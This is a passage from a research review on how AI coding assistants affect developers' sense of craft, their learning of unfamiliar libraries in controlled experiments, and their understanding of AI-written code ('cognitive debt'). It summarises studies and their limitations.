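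Like other volunteered accounts, these essays show what an experience is like but not how common it is. Lawson's description of his attention wandering during a review, for example, gives researchers something specific to ask about. But the writers are experienced and mostly well known, and people with mild or changeable feelings are less likely to write essays about them. Hashimoto states that he doesn't work for, invest in or advise any AI company, but Ball and some of the others have such ties.

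The essays are also not independent of one another. Orchard was responding to Lawson, who then adopted Orchard's terms in his second essay. *Why craft-lovers are losing their craft* (Hong, 2026) adopts them too. The same few developers also appear in journalism and research. Willison (2026) notes that he and Ptacek were among the more than 70 developers Clive Thompson interviewed for the *New York Times Magazine*, and Willison and Hashimoto are two of the four programmers whose writings Ververs and colleagues studied. Five sources that describe the same division between developers may therefore all be drawing on one conversation.

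Less prominent developers report similar pleasure. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, whose sample skewed towards enthusiasts, respondents rated their enjoyment of coding with agents, compared with coding without them, at 5.11 out of 6. One said coding with agents felt "like rediscovering computers again for the first time".

### Competence, autonomy and other people

The Anthropic engineer with 25 years of experience valued being good at something, so the act of coding and its result don't fully explain their reaction. Chris Coyier, a web developer, responded similarly to Lawson's essay. He had thought that writing useful code was his main contribution, and he asks in what ways he is still useful if it isn't (Coyier, 2026). A better product doesn't comfort someone in this position, because he doubts his own worth when the AI's work is good.

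Such cases are consistent with *self-determination theory*, a psychological theory of motivation. It holds that people need to feel competent, autonomous (that they direct their own actions) and connected to others. An AI tool can strengthen one of these feelings and weaken another in the same person.

In interviews from May and August 2025, reported in Appiah's *Developer Productivity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), 12 senior engineers described moving from "coder to conductor". AI gave them more autonomy, but the fear of losing skills threatened their sense of competence. *Human-AI Programming Role Optimization* (2025) quotes a developer who also compared working with AI to conducting an orchestra instead of playing every instrument. This developer found autonomy in directing the whole solution rather than in writing each line. Another thought that competence now meant making good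 use of what a team of AI agents "knows". A developer who accepts that definition doesn't have to feel less competent when an agent writes better code than she does.

Some developers also value the connection to other people. One reader of Lawson's essay had contributed two small changes to Pinafore, a web application that Lawson had built with great care. Lawson reviewed the code, improved it and credited the reader in the release notes. The reader could perhaps now generate a similar application alone, but then the two would never have met. "That is the craft", the reader wrote. "And you can't do it alone."

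Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code team, which makes one of these tools, felt that work "could start being a lonely experience" because everyone spent so much time with their agents. The team introduced hackathons and pair-programming lunches, and Fung, its head of engineering, considers both successful. Responses in Anthropic's earlier interviews were more mixed. About half of the interviewees said that their collaboration had not changed, and one found it more fun to go back and forth with Claude than with people because they could be pickier with Claude.

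### How developers defend or revise their identity

*Identity work* is researchers' term for the effort to form, repair or change one's idea of oneself at work. In *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals*, Melegati (2026) argues that AI will prompt different identity work in developers and testers. The paper is a research agenda with no interviews or survey of its own. It builds on older studies, including a survey of 220 software professionals in four countries, some of whom described testers as second-class citizens who struggle for recognition. If AI writes the code and developers check it, developers will do more of the checking work that many of them have looked down on.

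Melegati builds on an interview study that was limited to one company and didn't compare roles. For *Generative AI in the Software Engineering Domain*, Schmitt, Gajos and Mokryn (2024) surveyed 35 engineers at an American software company in mid-2023 and interviewed 11. At the time, the engineers could choose whether to use tools such as ChatGPT. Juniors worried about losing ownership of their work, so they insisted on doing enough of it themselves to learn from it. Seniors worried about losing control of code for which they were responsible, so they stressed their accountability for it.

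Schmitt and colleagues suggest that engineers also preserve their expertise when they protect their identity. This is plausible, because someone who is proud of understanding her code has a reason to keep studying it. But the study did not test anyone's skills. It also took place before agents could carry out whole tasks and before many employers expected people to use them.

A study from 2026 covers both of those conditions and compares roles. Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, interviewed 21 people at a Danish software company with 1,200 employees, about a year after it had begun to promote AI. Most used Claude Code, the Claude desktop app or both, and 19 of the 21 had worked in the industry for at least ten years. The researchers counted how many people in each role described a disruption of their identity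 or a loss of meaning and satisfaction:

| Role | Interviewed | Disrupted craft identity | Loss of meaning and satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Architects | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Testers | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Senior managers | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Alami and colleagues think that AI hurts most when it takes over the activity through which people exercise their expertise. It took over writing code from the engineers, but it helped a test engineer find gaps in her tests, and she enjoyed working with it. Even one person in one role could have both reactions. An architect was delighted to have "a developer in my back pocket" to build prototypes, but he also complained that AI was taking "all the fun parts" and had made him a "prompt monkey".

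The engineers often described specific losses. One had been proud of his keyboard shortcuts and of how quickly he could find his way around a large program. He had worked hard on these skills, but they no longer counted for much. Another said the finished product felt like something he hadn't made.

All ten engineers mentioned such a loss, but this doesn't show that all ten were unhappy. A single matching remark in an interview of about 50 minutes was enough for a person to count. The researchers were looking for psychological costs and asked about concerns directly, and they also found little opposition to AI among interviewees. The contrast between roles is tentative because they interviewed only three architects and three testers. The paper's text also gives a test manager's fear that the profession would become "really boring" as an example of disrupted identity, although its table counts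 no testers under that heading.

Pressure from the company may have added to the losses. The company asked employees to rate their use of AI on a five-level scale and wanted them to reach the upper levels. The test manager believed that colleagues were "motivated to use AI by fear". Alami and colleagues conclude that AI itself causes the losses and that such pressure amplifies them, but a study of one company can't separate the two effects. Lawson and the veteran at Anthropic describe similar losses in other settings, so this company's policies were probably not the whole cause.

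Some participants responded by redefining their profession, coming to see themselves as directors of AI, guardians of the program's overall design or solvers of customers' problems. *Generative AI and Changes to Knowledge Work* reports that experience with AI helped programmers, scientists and coaches clarify what was central to their professions.

This kind of redefinition complicates the distinction between the act and the result, because developers who care about the result can disagree about what it is. One of the Danish engineers had "always thought the real part of the work was producing the code", because he saw code as the product that the company delivered and customers used. Another participant said that the job was "delivering software, not delivering code".

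A developer who says she only ever cared about results may therefore be reporting a lifelong preference, or she may have changed her view of the job to stay proud of it. Either could be true of the Anthropic engineer who discovered a love of results. Researchers can't tell which from an interview after the change, and Orchard's theory assumes the preference was there all along.

Other participants did not find a new definition that satisfied them. One engineer called losing the enjoyment of coding "not a nice feeling". Another, asked how he dealt with the greater mental burden of working with AI, answered, "I don't. I just keep going." Some looked for enjoyment outside paid work, like Lawson, who took up painting and returned to the guitar. The 23-year-old hobbyist can program without AI, but an employee whose company expects her to move up a five-level scale of AI use has much less choice.

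## Learning something new with an assistant: the controlled experiments

The Danish engineer who was proud of how quickly he could find his way around a large program built that skill through practice. Developers need this kind of practice throughout their careers, because new languages, libraries and systems keep appearing. If an assistant does much of it for them, they may finish the work without learning from it. To find out whether this happens, researchers have had people work with unfamiliar material, some with AI and some without, and then tested everyone without it.

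### How errors teach

The online shop might need to ask a payment company whether a customer's card is valid and a warehouse whether the item is in stock. *Asynchronous programming* lets the shop wait for both answers at once instead of one after the other. In Python, a developer usually has to put the word `await` before a call to a function written this way. If she forgets, Python sets up the stock check but never runs it, and prints a warning that it "was never awaited". To fix the program, she has to work out what the word does, and she will probably recognise the mistake next time. An assistant would have put the word in from the start, and the shop would have worked, but she might never have asked why the word was there.

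Learning research from before AI supports the general idea. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, summarise studies in which people remembered more when they had to produce or recall information themselves than when the immediate task was made as easy as possible. But not every error is useful. A mistyped variable name teaches a developer very little, and a beginner who stays stuck for an hour may learn nothing.

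### Fifty-two developers and an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether developers learn less with an assistant. The experiment used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming that is easy to use but not widely known. All 52 participants had more than a year of Python experience and had tried AI coding tools, but none had used Trio.

After a short warm-up without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. The second was to retrieve a set of records and handle any that were missing. Everyone had instructions, example code and web search. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request.

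Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Participants had to find bugs, read code and explain concepts in 14 questions worth a total of 27 points. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required writing code because they did not want syntax errors to affect the scores. Participants knew a quiz was coming, but the researchers also told them to finish the tasks as fast as they could and paid everyone a flat $150.

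Shen and Tamkin had difficulty keeping the comparison group from using AI. In the first pilot study, 35% of the group used it anyway, and in the second about 25% did so despite a stricter warning. The researchers then moved to a different recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

These are the main results:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score | about 50% | about 65% |
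| Average time on the tasks | about 23 min | about 25 min |
| Finished the second task | 26 of 26 | 22 of 26 |
| Errors met (median) | 1 | 3 |

The difference in quiz scores was fairly large (*d* = 0.738, *p* = 0.010). If scores followed a bell curve, a random participant from the unaided group would outscore a random participant from the AI group about 70% of the time. With only 26 people in each group, though, the size of the effect is uncertain. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 1 to 7 points out of 27.

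The AI group was not significantly faster (*p* = 0.391), but the assistant may still have saved time. Four unaided participants had not finished at the 35-minute limit, so the average understates how long the unaided group needed. In the last pilot, with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster because the unaided participants had trouble with ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main study. How much time an assistant saves may therefore depend on how many such obstacles a task contains.

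People saved little time partly because they spent so much of it talking to the assistant. Some asked up to 15 questions, and some spent as much as 11 minutes writing them. Only 16 of the 25 AI users whose screens the researchers could watch asked it for any code.

### Did the missing errors cause the missing knowledge?

Several results fit the idea that people learn from errors. Unaided participants ran into many more errors involving Trio, including the warning about a missing `await`, and the quiz covered the concepts behind those errors. The gap between the groups' scores was largest on questions about finding bugs and smallest on questions about reading code. Both groups had read code during the tasks, but the unaided group had fixed more errors.

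The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. The researchers assigned the assistant at random, so it very probably caused the lower scores. But besides meeting fewer errors, the AI group spent less time actively writing code, and some of its members admitted to reading the introduction to Trio less closely. Either difference could also have lowered scores. The comparison between types of question was also exploratory, because the researchers had not committed to it before seeing the data. They could isolate the effect of errors by comparing an assistant that repairs errors with one that explains concepts but leaves the repairs to the learner.

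### What "17% lower" means

Shen and Tamkin report that AI use reduced the quiz score by 17%, a widely repeated figure that is easy to misread. The drop was about 17 percentage points, from 67% to about 50%. A relative drop of 17% would have left the AI group at about 56%.

In the text of its summary of the study, Anthropic gives the averages as 50% and 67%. The difference is 17 *percentage points*, and relative to the unaided group's score the loss is

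$$\frac{67 - 50}{67} \approx 25\%$$

The chart in the same summary, however, puts the unaided group at about 65%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points, which is

$$\frac{4.15}{27} \approx 15.4\%$$

of the maximum score. This matches the chart better than the text. The published figures are therefore slightly inconsistent, but all of them fit a simple description. The AI group got about half of the available points and the unaided group about two thirds, so the AI group scored roughly a quarter lower.

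### Who the participants were

Anthropic also describes the participants as "mostly junior", but the paper reports that 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less. Some of the 29 may have held junior positions, since years of coding can include time before a first job and most participants were between 25 and 35, but they were not beginners. The study is better evidence about experienced programmers learning a new library than about people learning to program.

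The unaided group scored higher at each level of experience, which suggests that even experienced developers learn less with an assistant, at least when the material is new to them. The comparison is imprecise, particularly at the lowest level of experience, where each group had only two people.

Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in a fellowship programme there. The company had no commercial reason to exaggerate the harm done by tools like its own.

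### Enjoyment and the feeling of having learned

Both groups reported enjoying the tasks a great deal. The AI group found them easier, but the unaided group felt it had learned more. Participants' impressions of their own learning therefore matched the direction of the measured difference, unlike the impressions of speed in METR's 2025 trial. Developers may notice gaps in their knowledge more easily than time saved, though these participants had also just taken a quiz that exposed the gaps.

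The written comments are more revealing than the ratings. One participant in the AI group wrote, "I feel like I got lazy." Another wished they had taken the time to understand the assistant's explanations. Several people in the unaided group called the tasks fun. Only about a quarter of participants left comments, so we can't tell from them which group enjoyed the tasks more. But some developers enjoyed struggling with a new library for half an hour, and others finished with the assistant's help and were a little disappointed in themselves.

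### Six ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into groups by how they had worked. The table uses the group names Shen and Tamkin chose.

| Pattern | What participants did | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive AI reliance | Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
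| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly asked the assistant to check or repair code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Hybrid code-explanation | Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Generation-then-comprehension | Got the code first, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

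The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the average unaided participant. Those who delegated everything were the fastest but got only 39% of the points. People who kept asking the assistant to find their mistakes took the longest and had the lowest scores.

People chose how to use the assistant, so the table shouldn't be read as a set of instructions. Someone who already understood asynchronous programming in another library might have asked sharper questions and scored higher on the quiz whatever she did. Someone who was badly lost would have asked the assistant for more fixes. In both cases, the pattern of use would be a sign of what the person already knew as well as a possible cause of what she learned. Anthropic says the comparison doesn't establish a causal link.

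The groups are also tiny. If one of the two people in the top group had scored ten points lower, the group's average would have dropped from 86% to about 67%. The broad division between people who sought explanations and people who didn't is more believable than the ranking of the six patterns.

One comparison counts against the popular advice to retype AI-written code instead of pasting it. Nine participants mostly pasted the assistant's code and nine typed it out by hand. The typists took longer, but their quiz scores were not notably different. These groups were self-selected too, so retyping could still help a little, but it evidently doesn't force anyone to think about the code.

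### Agents, and what a quiz can't measure

Participants in the Trio study used a chat assistant, but many developers now hand whole tasks to agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further. An agent can start from the task description alone, whereas someone using a chat assistant at least has to reread the task and decide what to ask. In the recordings, people visibly thought about their questions.

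A small study of people using such a tool suggests the same. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026) asked four software engineers about a script that the agent Cline had just produced for them. None could say how many functions it contained. Asked why they had or hadn't changed the code, one answered "It worked" and another "I trust Cline". But a developer can understand a script without knowing how many functions it has, and four people are too few to show what is typical. A developer who saves half an hour with an agent might also spend ten minutes of it asking how the code works, as the two highest scorers did with the Trio assistant.

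Participants took the quiz minutes after the tasks, so it can't show what they would have remembered a week later or how quickly they could have relearned what they had forgotten. It measured knowledge about Trio, not the ability to build something with it. Participants also didn't need Trio for a job, and a developer who will use a library every day has more reason to study it and many more chances to learn. No group had help from a person, and a colleague who wrote the solution for them might have held back learning just as much.

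### What students remembered two days later

Bergh and Vassar's experiment also deals with timing, though with much less experienced people. They gave first-year computer science students at an Australian university 30 minutes to do three short programming tasks in C. One group had ChatGPT, running GPT-4.5, and the other had Google with its AI features switched off. The researchers then asked ten open questions about the tasks and repeated them 48 hours later. Three markers scored the answers without knowing which group each student was in. The analysis covers 55 students.

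| Average share of points | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Questions immediately afterwards | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Questions after 48 hours | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Students with ChatGPT produced better programs than students without AI but remembered less about them. The gap in memory was almost the same after two days as at the start, so they had taken in less to begin with, and there was no sign that they forgot faster. Right after the tasks, 48% of the students with ChatGPT could accurately recall a line of code they had submitted, compared with 85% of those without AI.

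These results partly measure how well students remembered their own solutions, rather than how much C they learned. Some questions were about general programming concepts, but others were about details of the student's solution. Students naturally remember less about code they didn't write, and they might still have learned how to write a similar program. Bergh and Vassar did not test this by giving them a new problem to solve alone.

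Time is another possible explanation. The ChatGPT group spent an average of 16 minutes on the tasks, and the other group spent 24. The ChatGPT group may have remembered less because they thought less deeply or because they had eight fewer minutes with the material. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If time is the cause, students could make up the loss by studying the finished program for the eight minutes they saved.

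The students with ChatGPT also regarded less of the submitted code as their own, 45% on average compared with 81% in the other group. An assistant can evidently weaken the sense of authorship within half an hour. The Danish engineer similarly complained that the finished product felt like something he hadn't made, but the students had only just started to program and had no established craft to lose.

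### Giving up sooner

Learning from errors requires people to keep trying when they are stuck. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied whether using AI briefly makes people less willing to do this. Their three experiments had 1,222 participants in total. None involved programming; two used fraction problems and one used reading comprehension.

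In each experiment, Liu and colleagues randomly chose which participants could use an assistant based on GPT-5 for most of the problems. They had given it the solutions in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right one. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. There was no penalty for skipping a problem or getting it wrong, so the researchers treat a skip as a sign of giving up.

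| Last three problems | Correct, after using AI | Correct, no AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed people who were bad at fractions from the unaided group, but people in the AI group could pass by copying answers. The second experiment was larger and selected participants with a test taken before anyone had AI. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.239).

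People did worse after losing the assistant in all three experiments, so the evidence for that effect is fairly good. The evidence that they gave up sooner is mixed. Even where people did skip more problems, they may have been annoyed at suddenly losing a useful tool, or found the last problems harder because they had practised less. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's idea of how long a problem should take. That would matter for debugging, where a developer can search for hours before anything works, but nobody in these experiments had to persist for more than a few minutes.

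The second experiment also shows why comparisons between styles of use can mislead. Participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the last problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People who had the assistant but reported not using it solved 89%, while the control group, who never had it, solved 77%. Hardly anyone in these last two groups had used AI, so AI use can't explain most of the 12-point difference between them. The people who chose not to use the assistant were probably better at fractions or more determined. Differences of that kind could also contribute to the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints, and could account for much of the spread among the six patterns in the Trio study.

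### Programming experiments that found no loss

Other experiments with learners have had more favourable results. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of people learning to program, mostly university students, with 1,069 participants. Where the final exam allowed AI, students who had learned with it did much better than those who had learned without it (an effect size of 0.76, on a scale much like Cohen's *d*). Where the exam did not allow AI, the difference was close to zero (−0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.24).

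Only the second result measures skill formation, since the first measures performance with help. On average, these students neither gained nor lost ability by learning with AI. Results varied a lot between studies, and six of the ten did not assign students at random. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a typical loss as large as the one in the Trio experiment.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) summarises randomized experiments in which students took tests without AI, including programming experiments by Kazemitabaar, Bassner, Lehmann and their colleagues. The next table lists these with the two described above. Effects are in standard deviations, and a minus sign means that people who had used AI scored lower.

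| Experiment | Participants | Subject | Effect on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | Trio | −0.74 |
| Bergh and Vassar | 55 first-year students | C | −0.71 at once, −0.77 after 48 hours |
| Bassner and colleagues | 275 university students | Java | −0.01 with ChatGPT |
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | 69 children aged 10–17 | Python | −0.05 at once, +0.41 after a week |
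| Lehmann and colleagues, first experiment | 107 university students | Python | +0.25 |
| Lehmann and colleagues, second experiment | 69 university students | Python | +0.42 |

None of the positive results is clearly distinguishable from chance, so the lower rows don't show that AI helps people learn to program. But they make it unlikely that an assistant always does serious harm. Two experiments found large losses, but their designs could have made the losses larger. Shen and Tamkin told developers to hurry and paid them the same regardless of how much they learned, and Bergh and Vassar asked students about their own solutions. The children in Kazemitabaar's experiment, by contrast, had ten sessions. These differences are a plausible explanation for the differing results, but no experiment has varied them one at a time.

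### When AI access raised test scores

Contractor and Reyes also ran their own experiment and found a gain. They gave 211 students at an American college up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. They randomly chose which students could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the control group got 56% of the questions right and the AI group about 7 percentage points more. A week later, the AI group was still ahead by about 4 points, though chance could more easily explain that difference (*p* = 0.068).

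The gains are modest. The first test had only five questions, so the 7-point gain is about a third of a question per student. Some students broke the rules during that test, more often in the AI group. Leaving out those who admitted it reduces the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second test, so its smaller result is more trustworthy.

The AI group also enjoyed the session somewhat more, rating it about 5.8 out of 10 compared with 5.2 (*p* = 0.063). They spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching. A student who spends less time wording an essay has more time to learn how gene editing works.

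This suggests one reason the result differs from the Trio experiment. Both groups of students worked for almost the same length of time, so those with AI used the minutes it saved to learn more about the topic. They also had an incentive to learn, since each correct answer earned a ticket in a lottery for $100 prizes, whereas the developers were supposed to finish quickly. The material also differed. A clear explanation may be enough to learn a fact about carbon capture, but learning to find bugs probably takes some practice.

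Contractor and Reyes collected 14 earlier experiments, in subjects from mathematics to dentistry, in which students who had used AI scored an average of 0.19 standard deviations higher on unaided tests. They included only studies of students, which leaves out the developers in the Trio experiment and the online participants in Liu and colleagues' work. The average therefore reflects education, where learning is the purpose of the task, rather than software jobs, where it is usually a by-product of getting something to work.

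### Designs that help people learn

To find out whether a particular way of using AI is better, researchers have to assign it by chance. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that gave everyone the same AI tool but steered some of them towards a different way of using it. In four, the steered group did better on a later test:

| What the researchers changed | Improvement on the later test |
|---|---|
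| Told the AI to tutor and withhold answers | 0.18 |
| Gave learners written guidance on using the AI | 0.22 |
| Led learners through a structured sequence of prompts | 0.78 |
| Required learners to take notes | 0.13 to 0.14 |

The improvements are relative to people who used the AI freely, so the steered group did not necessarily do better than people with no AI. The first row comes from an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 839 school students practising mathematics in Turkey. Students with ordinary GPT-4 later scored 0.19 standard deviations below those who had practised without AI, while students with the tutoring version scored only 0.01 below, so the tutor prevented the loss but did not produce a gain. Structured prompts did better in an experiment by Hou and colleagues with 95 undergraduates who were studying construction engineering material for the first time. Students who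 followed the prompts scored 0.86 standard deviations above those who had only lecture slides, while free use of the same AI made almost no difference.

Two of the interventions failed to improve learning. Franco and colleagues gave language learners written advice on using ChatGPT to learn, and the learners pasted in fewer questions, but their exam scores did not rise. Bassner and colleagues gave some of their Java students a specially built tutor, and these students learned no more than those with ordinary ChatGPT. It is therefore not enough to stop people from copying answers, because they also have to do something useful instead.

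In programming, useful practice probably means writing and repairing code. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a trial in which 54 people learned with one of three tools: an ordinary chat assistant, an AI teacher, or a system that combined AI with a workbench where learners wrote, ran and debugged their own programs. The workbench group improved most, both among people who started with little knowledge and those who started with more. This fits the idea that people learn from errors. But the trial was small, and the researchers were testing their own system. No group learned without AI, so the trial can't show whether the workbench would be better than ordinary practice.

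A learner can also ask a general chatbot to withhold solutions, but it won't necessarily teach well. One of Bergh and Vassar's students asked ChatGPT to reply with questions and hints instead. The conversation became repetitive and contradictory, and the student ran out of time before finishing the second task. Some products now have learning modes, such as Study Mode in ChatGPT and Learning mode in Claude Code. Shen and Tamkin mention both as options for developers but did not test them.

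A developer who wants to learn from her assistant also has to work more slowly. In the Trio experiment, the people who asked for explanations along with their code took about 24 minutes, compared with 19.5 for those who delegated everything. If the explanations caused the first group's higher scores, the extra four and a half minutes would be well worth spending to understand a library that a developer will use for years. For a script she will run only once, she might reasonably skip the explanations.

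## Understanding code one did not write by hand

A developer who learns the Trio library can use that knowledge in any program built on it, but other knowledge is useful in only one program. To change an online shop safely, for example, she has to know which pages depend on the page count, and that the shop deliberately shows one page when it has nothing to sell. A mediocre programmer who built the shop has knowledge that a brilliant one lacks on her first day at the company.

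In 1985 the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that a program is both its source code and a theory in its developers' minds of what the program does, how it carries out their intentions and how they can change it. Developers build much of this theory as a by-product of writing code. To write the page count by hand, a developer has to find out where the shop uses it and decide what should happen when there are no products. This is *incidental learning*, which means learning about a system while solving some other problem in it. If she accepts an agent's version, she can still learn these things by reading it, but she can also finish the task without learning them.

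### Cognitive debt

*Cognitive debt*, also called comprehension debt, is the gap between how well people understand their software and how well they need to understand it for the work ahead. A developer who will never touch a shop's payment code has no cognitive debt from not understanding it. The term adapts *technical debt*, a metaphor that the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 for hastily written code that makes later changes slower.

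Margaret-Anne Storey (2026), a professor of computer science at the University of Victoria, brought the term "cognitive debt" to wide attention among developers with a blog post in February. Kosmyna and colleagues had already used it for reduced mental engagement in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, but Storey applied it to what software teams know about their systems. She described a team of students who, after seven or eight weeks, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts fitted together. The example illustrates the idea well but is weak evidence about AI, because a hurried team could get into the same state without it.

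*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) treats cognitive debt as a property of a team. No one has to understand everything, as long as the members together know enough and know whom to ask. The experiments so far have tested individuals, so they cover only part of Storey's idea.

### Finding faults in one's own code

The most direct test so far is *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), which analysed results from 35 students, academic staff and professional developers, who all knew some Java. Each person read three short task descriptions, one of which was to calculate an invoice from the type of customer and the size of the order. They then solved one task by hand, solved another with a chat assistant, and left the third unsolved. The researchers randomly assigned the tasks to these conditions, and both solutions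 had to pass their tests.

The researchers then planted four faults in each of the participant's two programs, such as a number that was off by one or a reversed condition. They planted five in a finished solution to the third task, which the participant had never seen. Participants searched all three programs for the faults without help. They had not known about the search beforehand, so they had no special reason to study their code.

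| | Written by hand | Produced with AI | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated search time per fault found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Found faults recognised from memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

The estimates of time per fault are adjusted for the task, the order of tasks and the participants' experience and skill. People needed about 22% less time per fault in code they had written by hand than in code they had produced with AI (*p* = 0.043). The confidence interval runs from about 1% to 38%, so the true difference could be substantial or close to zero. People needed 52% less time per fault in code they had produced with AI than in code they had not seen before, and this difference is much more certain (interval about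 40% to 62%). They evidently learned something about the code by prompting an assistant and fitting its output into a program.

In this experiment, AI saved people ten minutes of writing but added half a minute of searching. Counting time alone, a developer would have to search the same code about 20 times to use up the time she had saved. But people also missed more faults in the AI-produced code, roughly one extra fault for every three participants, and at work a single missed fault could take up more than ten minutes. Each task involved writing only one method, a small named block of code. Some participants noticed little difference at this size but expected it to grow with larger tasks.

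The experiment partly measured memory. People searched the code for faults in the same session they produced it in, and they recognised many because they remembered the original line. After six months, a developer may have forgotten even the lines she typed herself. She might remember the reasons for her design longer, but the experiment didn't test that.

People who kept more of the assistant's lines took longer per fault, as did people who copied more of the task description into their prompts. Those who did both were slowest. Oertel and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and people less interested in the task may have copied more and also searched less well. Participants did not use the time they saved to check the AI's code more thoroughly. Ten said they had checked it only superficially, and one summed up the approach as "tests pass, zap, done." Participants ran the program and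 its tests about as often as for code written by hand.

Before searching the code for faults, 12 of the 33 participants with usable interviews rated their understanding of the handwritten code higher, 3 rated the AI-generated code higher, and 18 gave both the same rating. People who gave higher ratings found faults faster, so the ratings were informative. After the search, all 33 agreed that they generally understand AI-generated code less well than their own, but by then the researchers had told them what the study was about.

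The assistant ran on Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, and could only chat. A developer who lets an agent write all the code and never reads it is probably closer to the "never seen" column than to the middle one.

### Students who used an agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half, chosen at random, used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt most of the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

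The students who used the agent finished faster and produced more accurate programs, but they did much worse on questions about their own code (*d* above 0.80). Many of the questions again tested memory, such as which functions the program contained. The agent users did not clearly do worse on questions about the effect of changing a given line, which is closer to what a developer needs to know.

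All the students then had 20 minutes to extend their programs using only the chatbot. Those who had used the agent did about as well as the others. Balepur and colleagues think the agent users' better starting code made up for their weaker understanding of it. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. That comparison is less trustworthy than the one between randomly assigned groups, because a student who got a poor result even with an agent may differ from one who got a poor result without it.

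The students recognised that they understood less with the agent, but they still preferred it to the chatbot. One asked "What's the point of learning all this" when AI can do the building.

### How developers notice that they have lost track

There are many accounts of the same problem at work. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) analyses 76 texts published between February 2025 and September 2026, mostly articles by practitioners, along with 11 from companies. The researchers did not interview or survey anyone. They give no counts of how often each complaint came up, because people who publish such articles don't represent developers in general. The texts also aren't independent of one another, since publication peaked in the month after Storey's first post and her own posts are among the 76. Storey also co-wrote the review.

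According to these writers, the loss stays hidden while the program works and becomes obvious when somebody has to change or explain it. They describe several signs:

- A developer can't explain a function she submitted, although it passes every test.
- She adds new features easily but struggles to fix a fault in code that is six months old.
- She pastes an error message into a chat before forming any idea of the cause.
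- Engineers avoid parts of the system that they no longer trust.
- Failures take longer to repair. One writer contrasts "a ten-minute fix" with a "four-hour forensic investigation" when nobody understands the system.

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh, and 93.1% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards. The experience is evidently common, but a developer could agree whether it had happened once or happened daily. The researchers also observed 14 developers at work. Those who understood the resulting code had either written it themselves or shared a team convention that it followed. Seniority made no such difference. For example, if all of a team's lists work the same way, a developer can follow a new one that an agent wrote.

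Some teams keep working with code they know they don't understand. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people who build coding agents, most of whom also use agents in their daily work. Interviewees described accepting code because it worked and putting off understanding it. One knew there was "a landmine in the AI-generated code" but felt there was no choice except to keep moving. Another said that when a fault appears in code people can't follow, they ask an AI to find the cause and fix it, then run tests to check that the old features still work.

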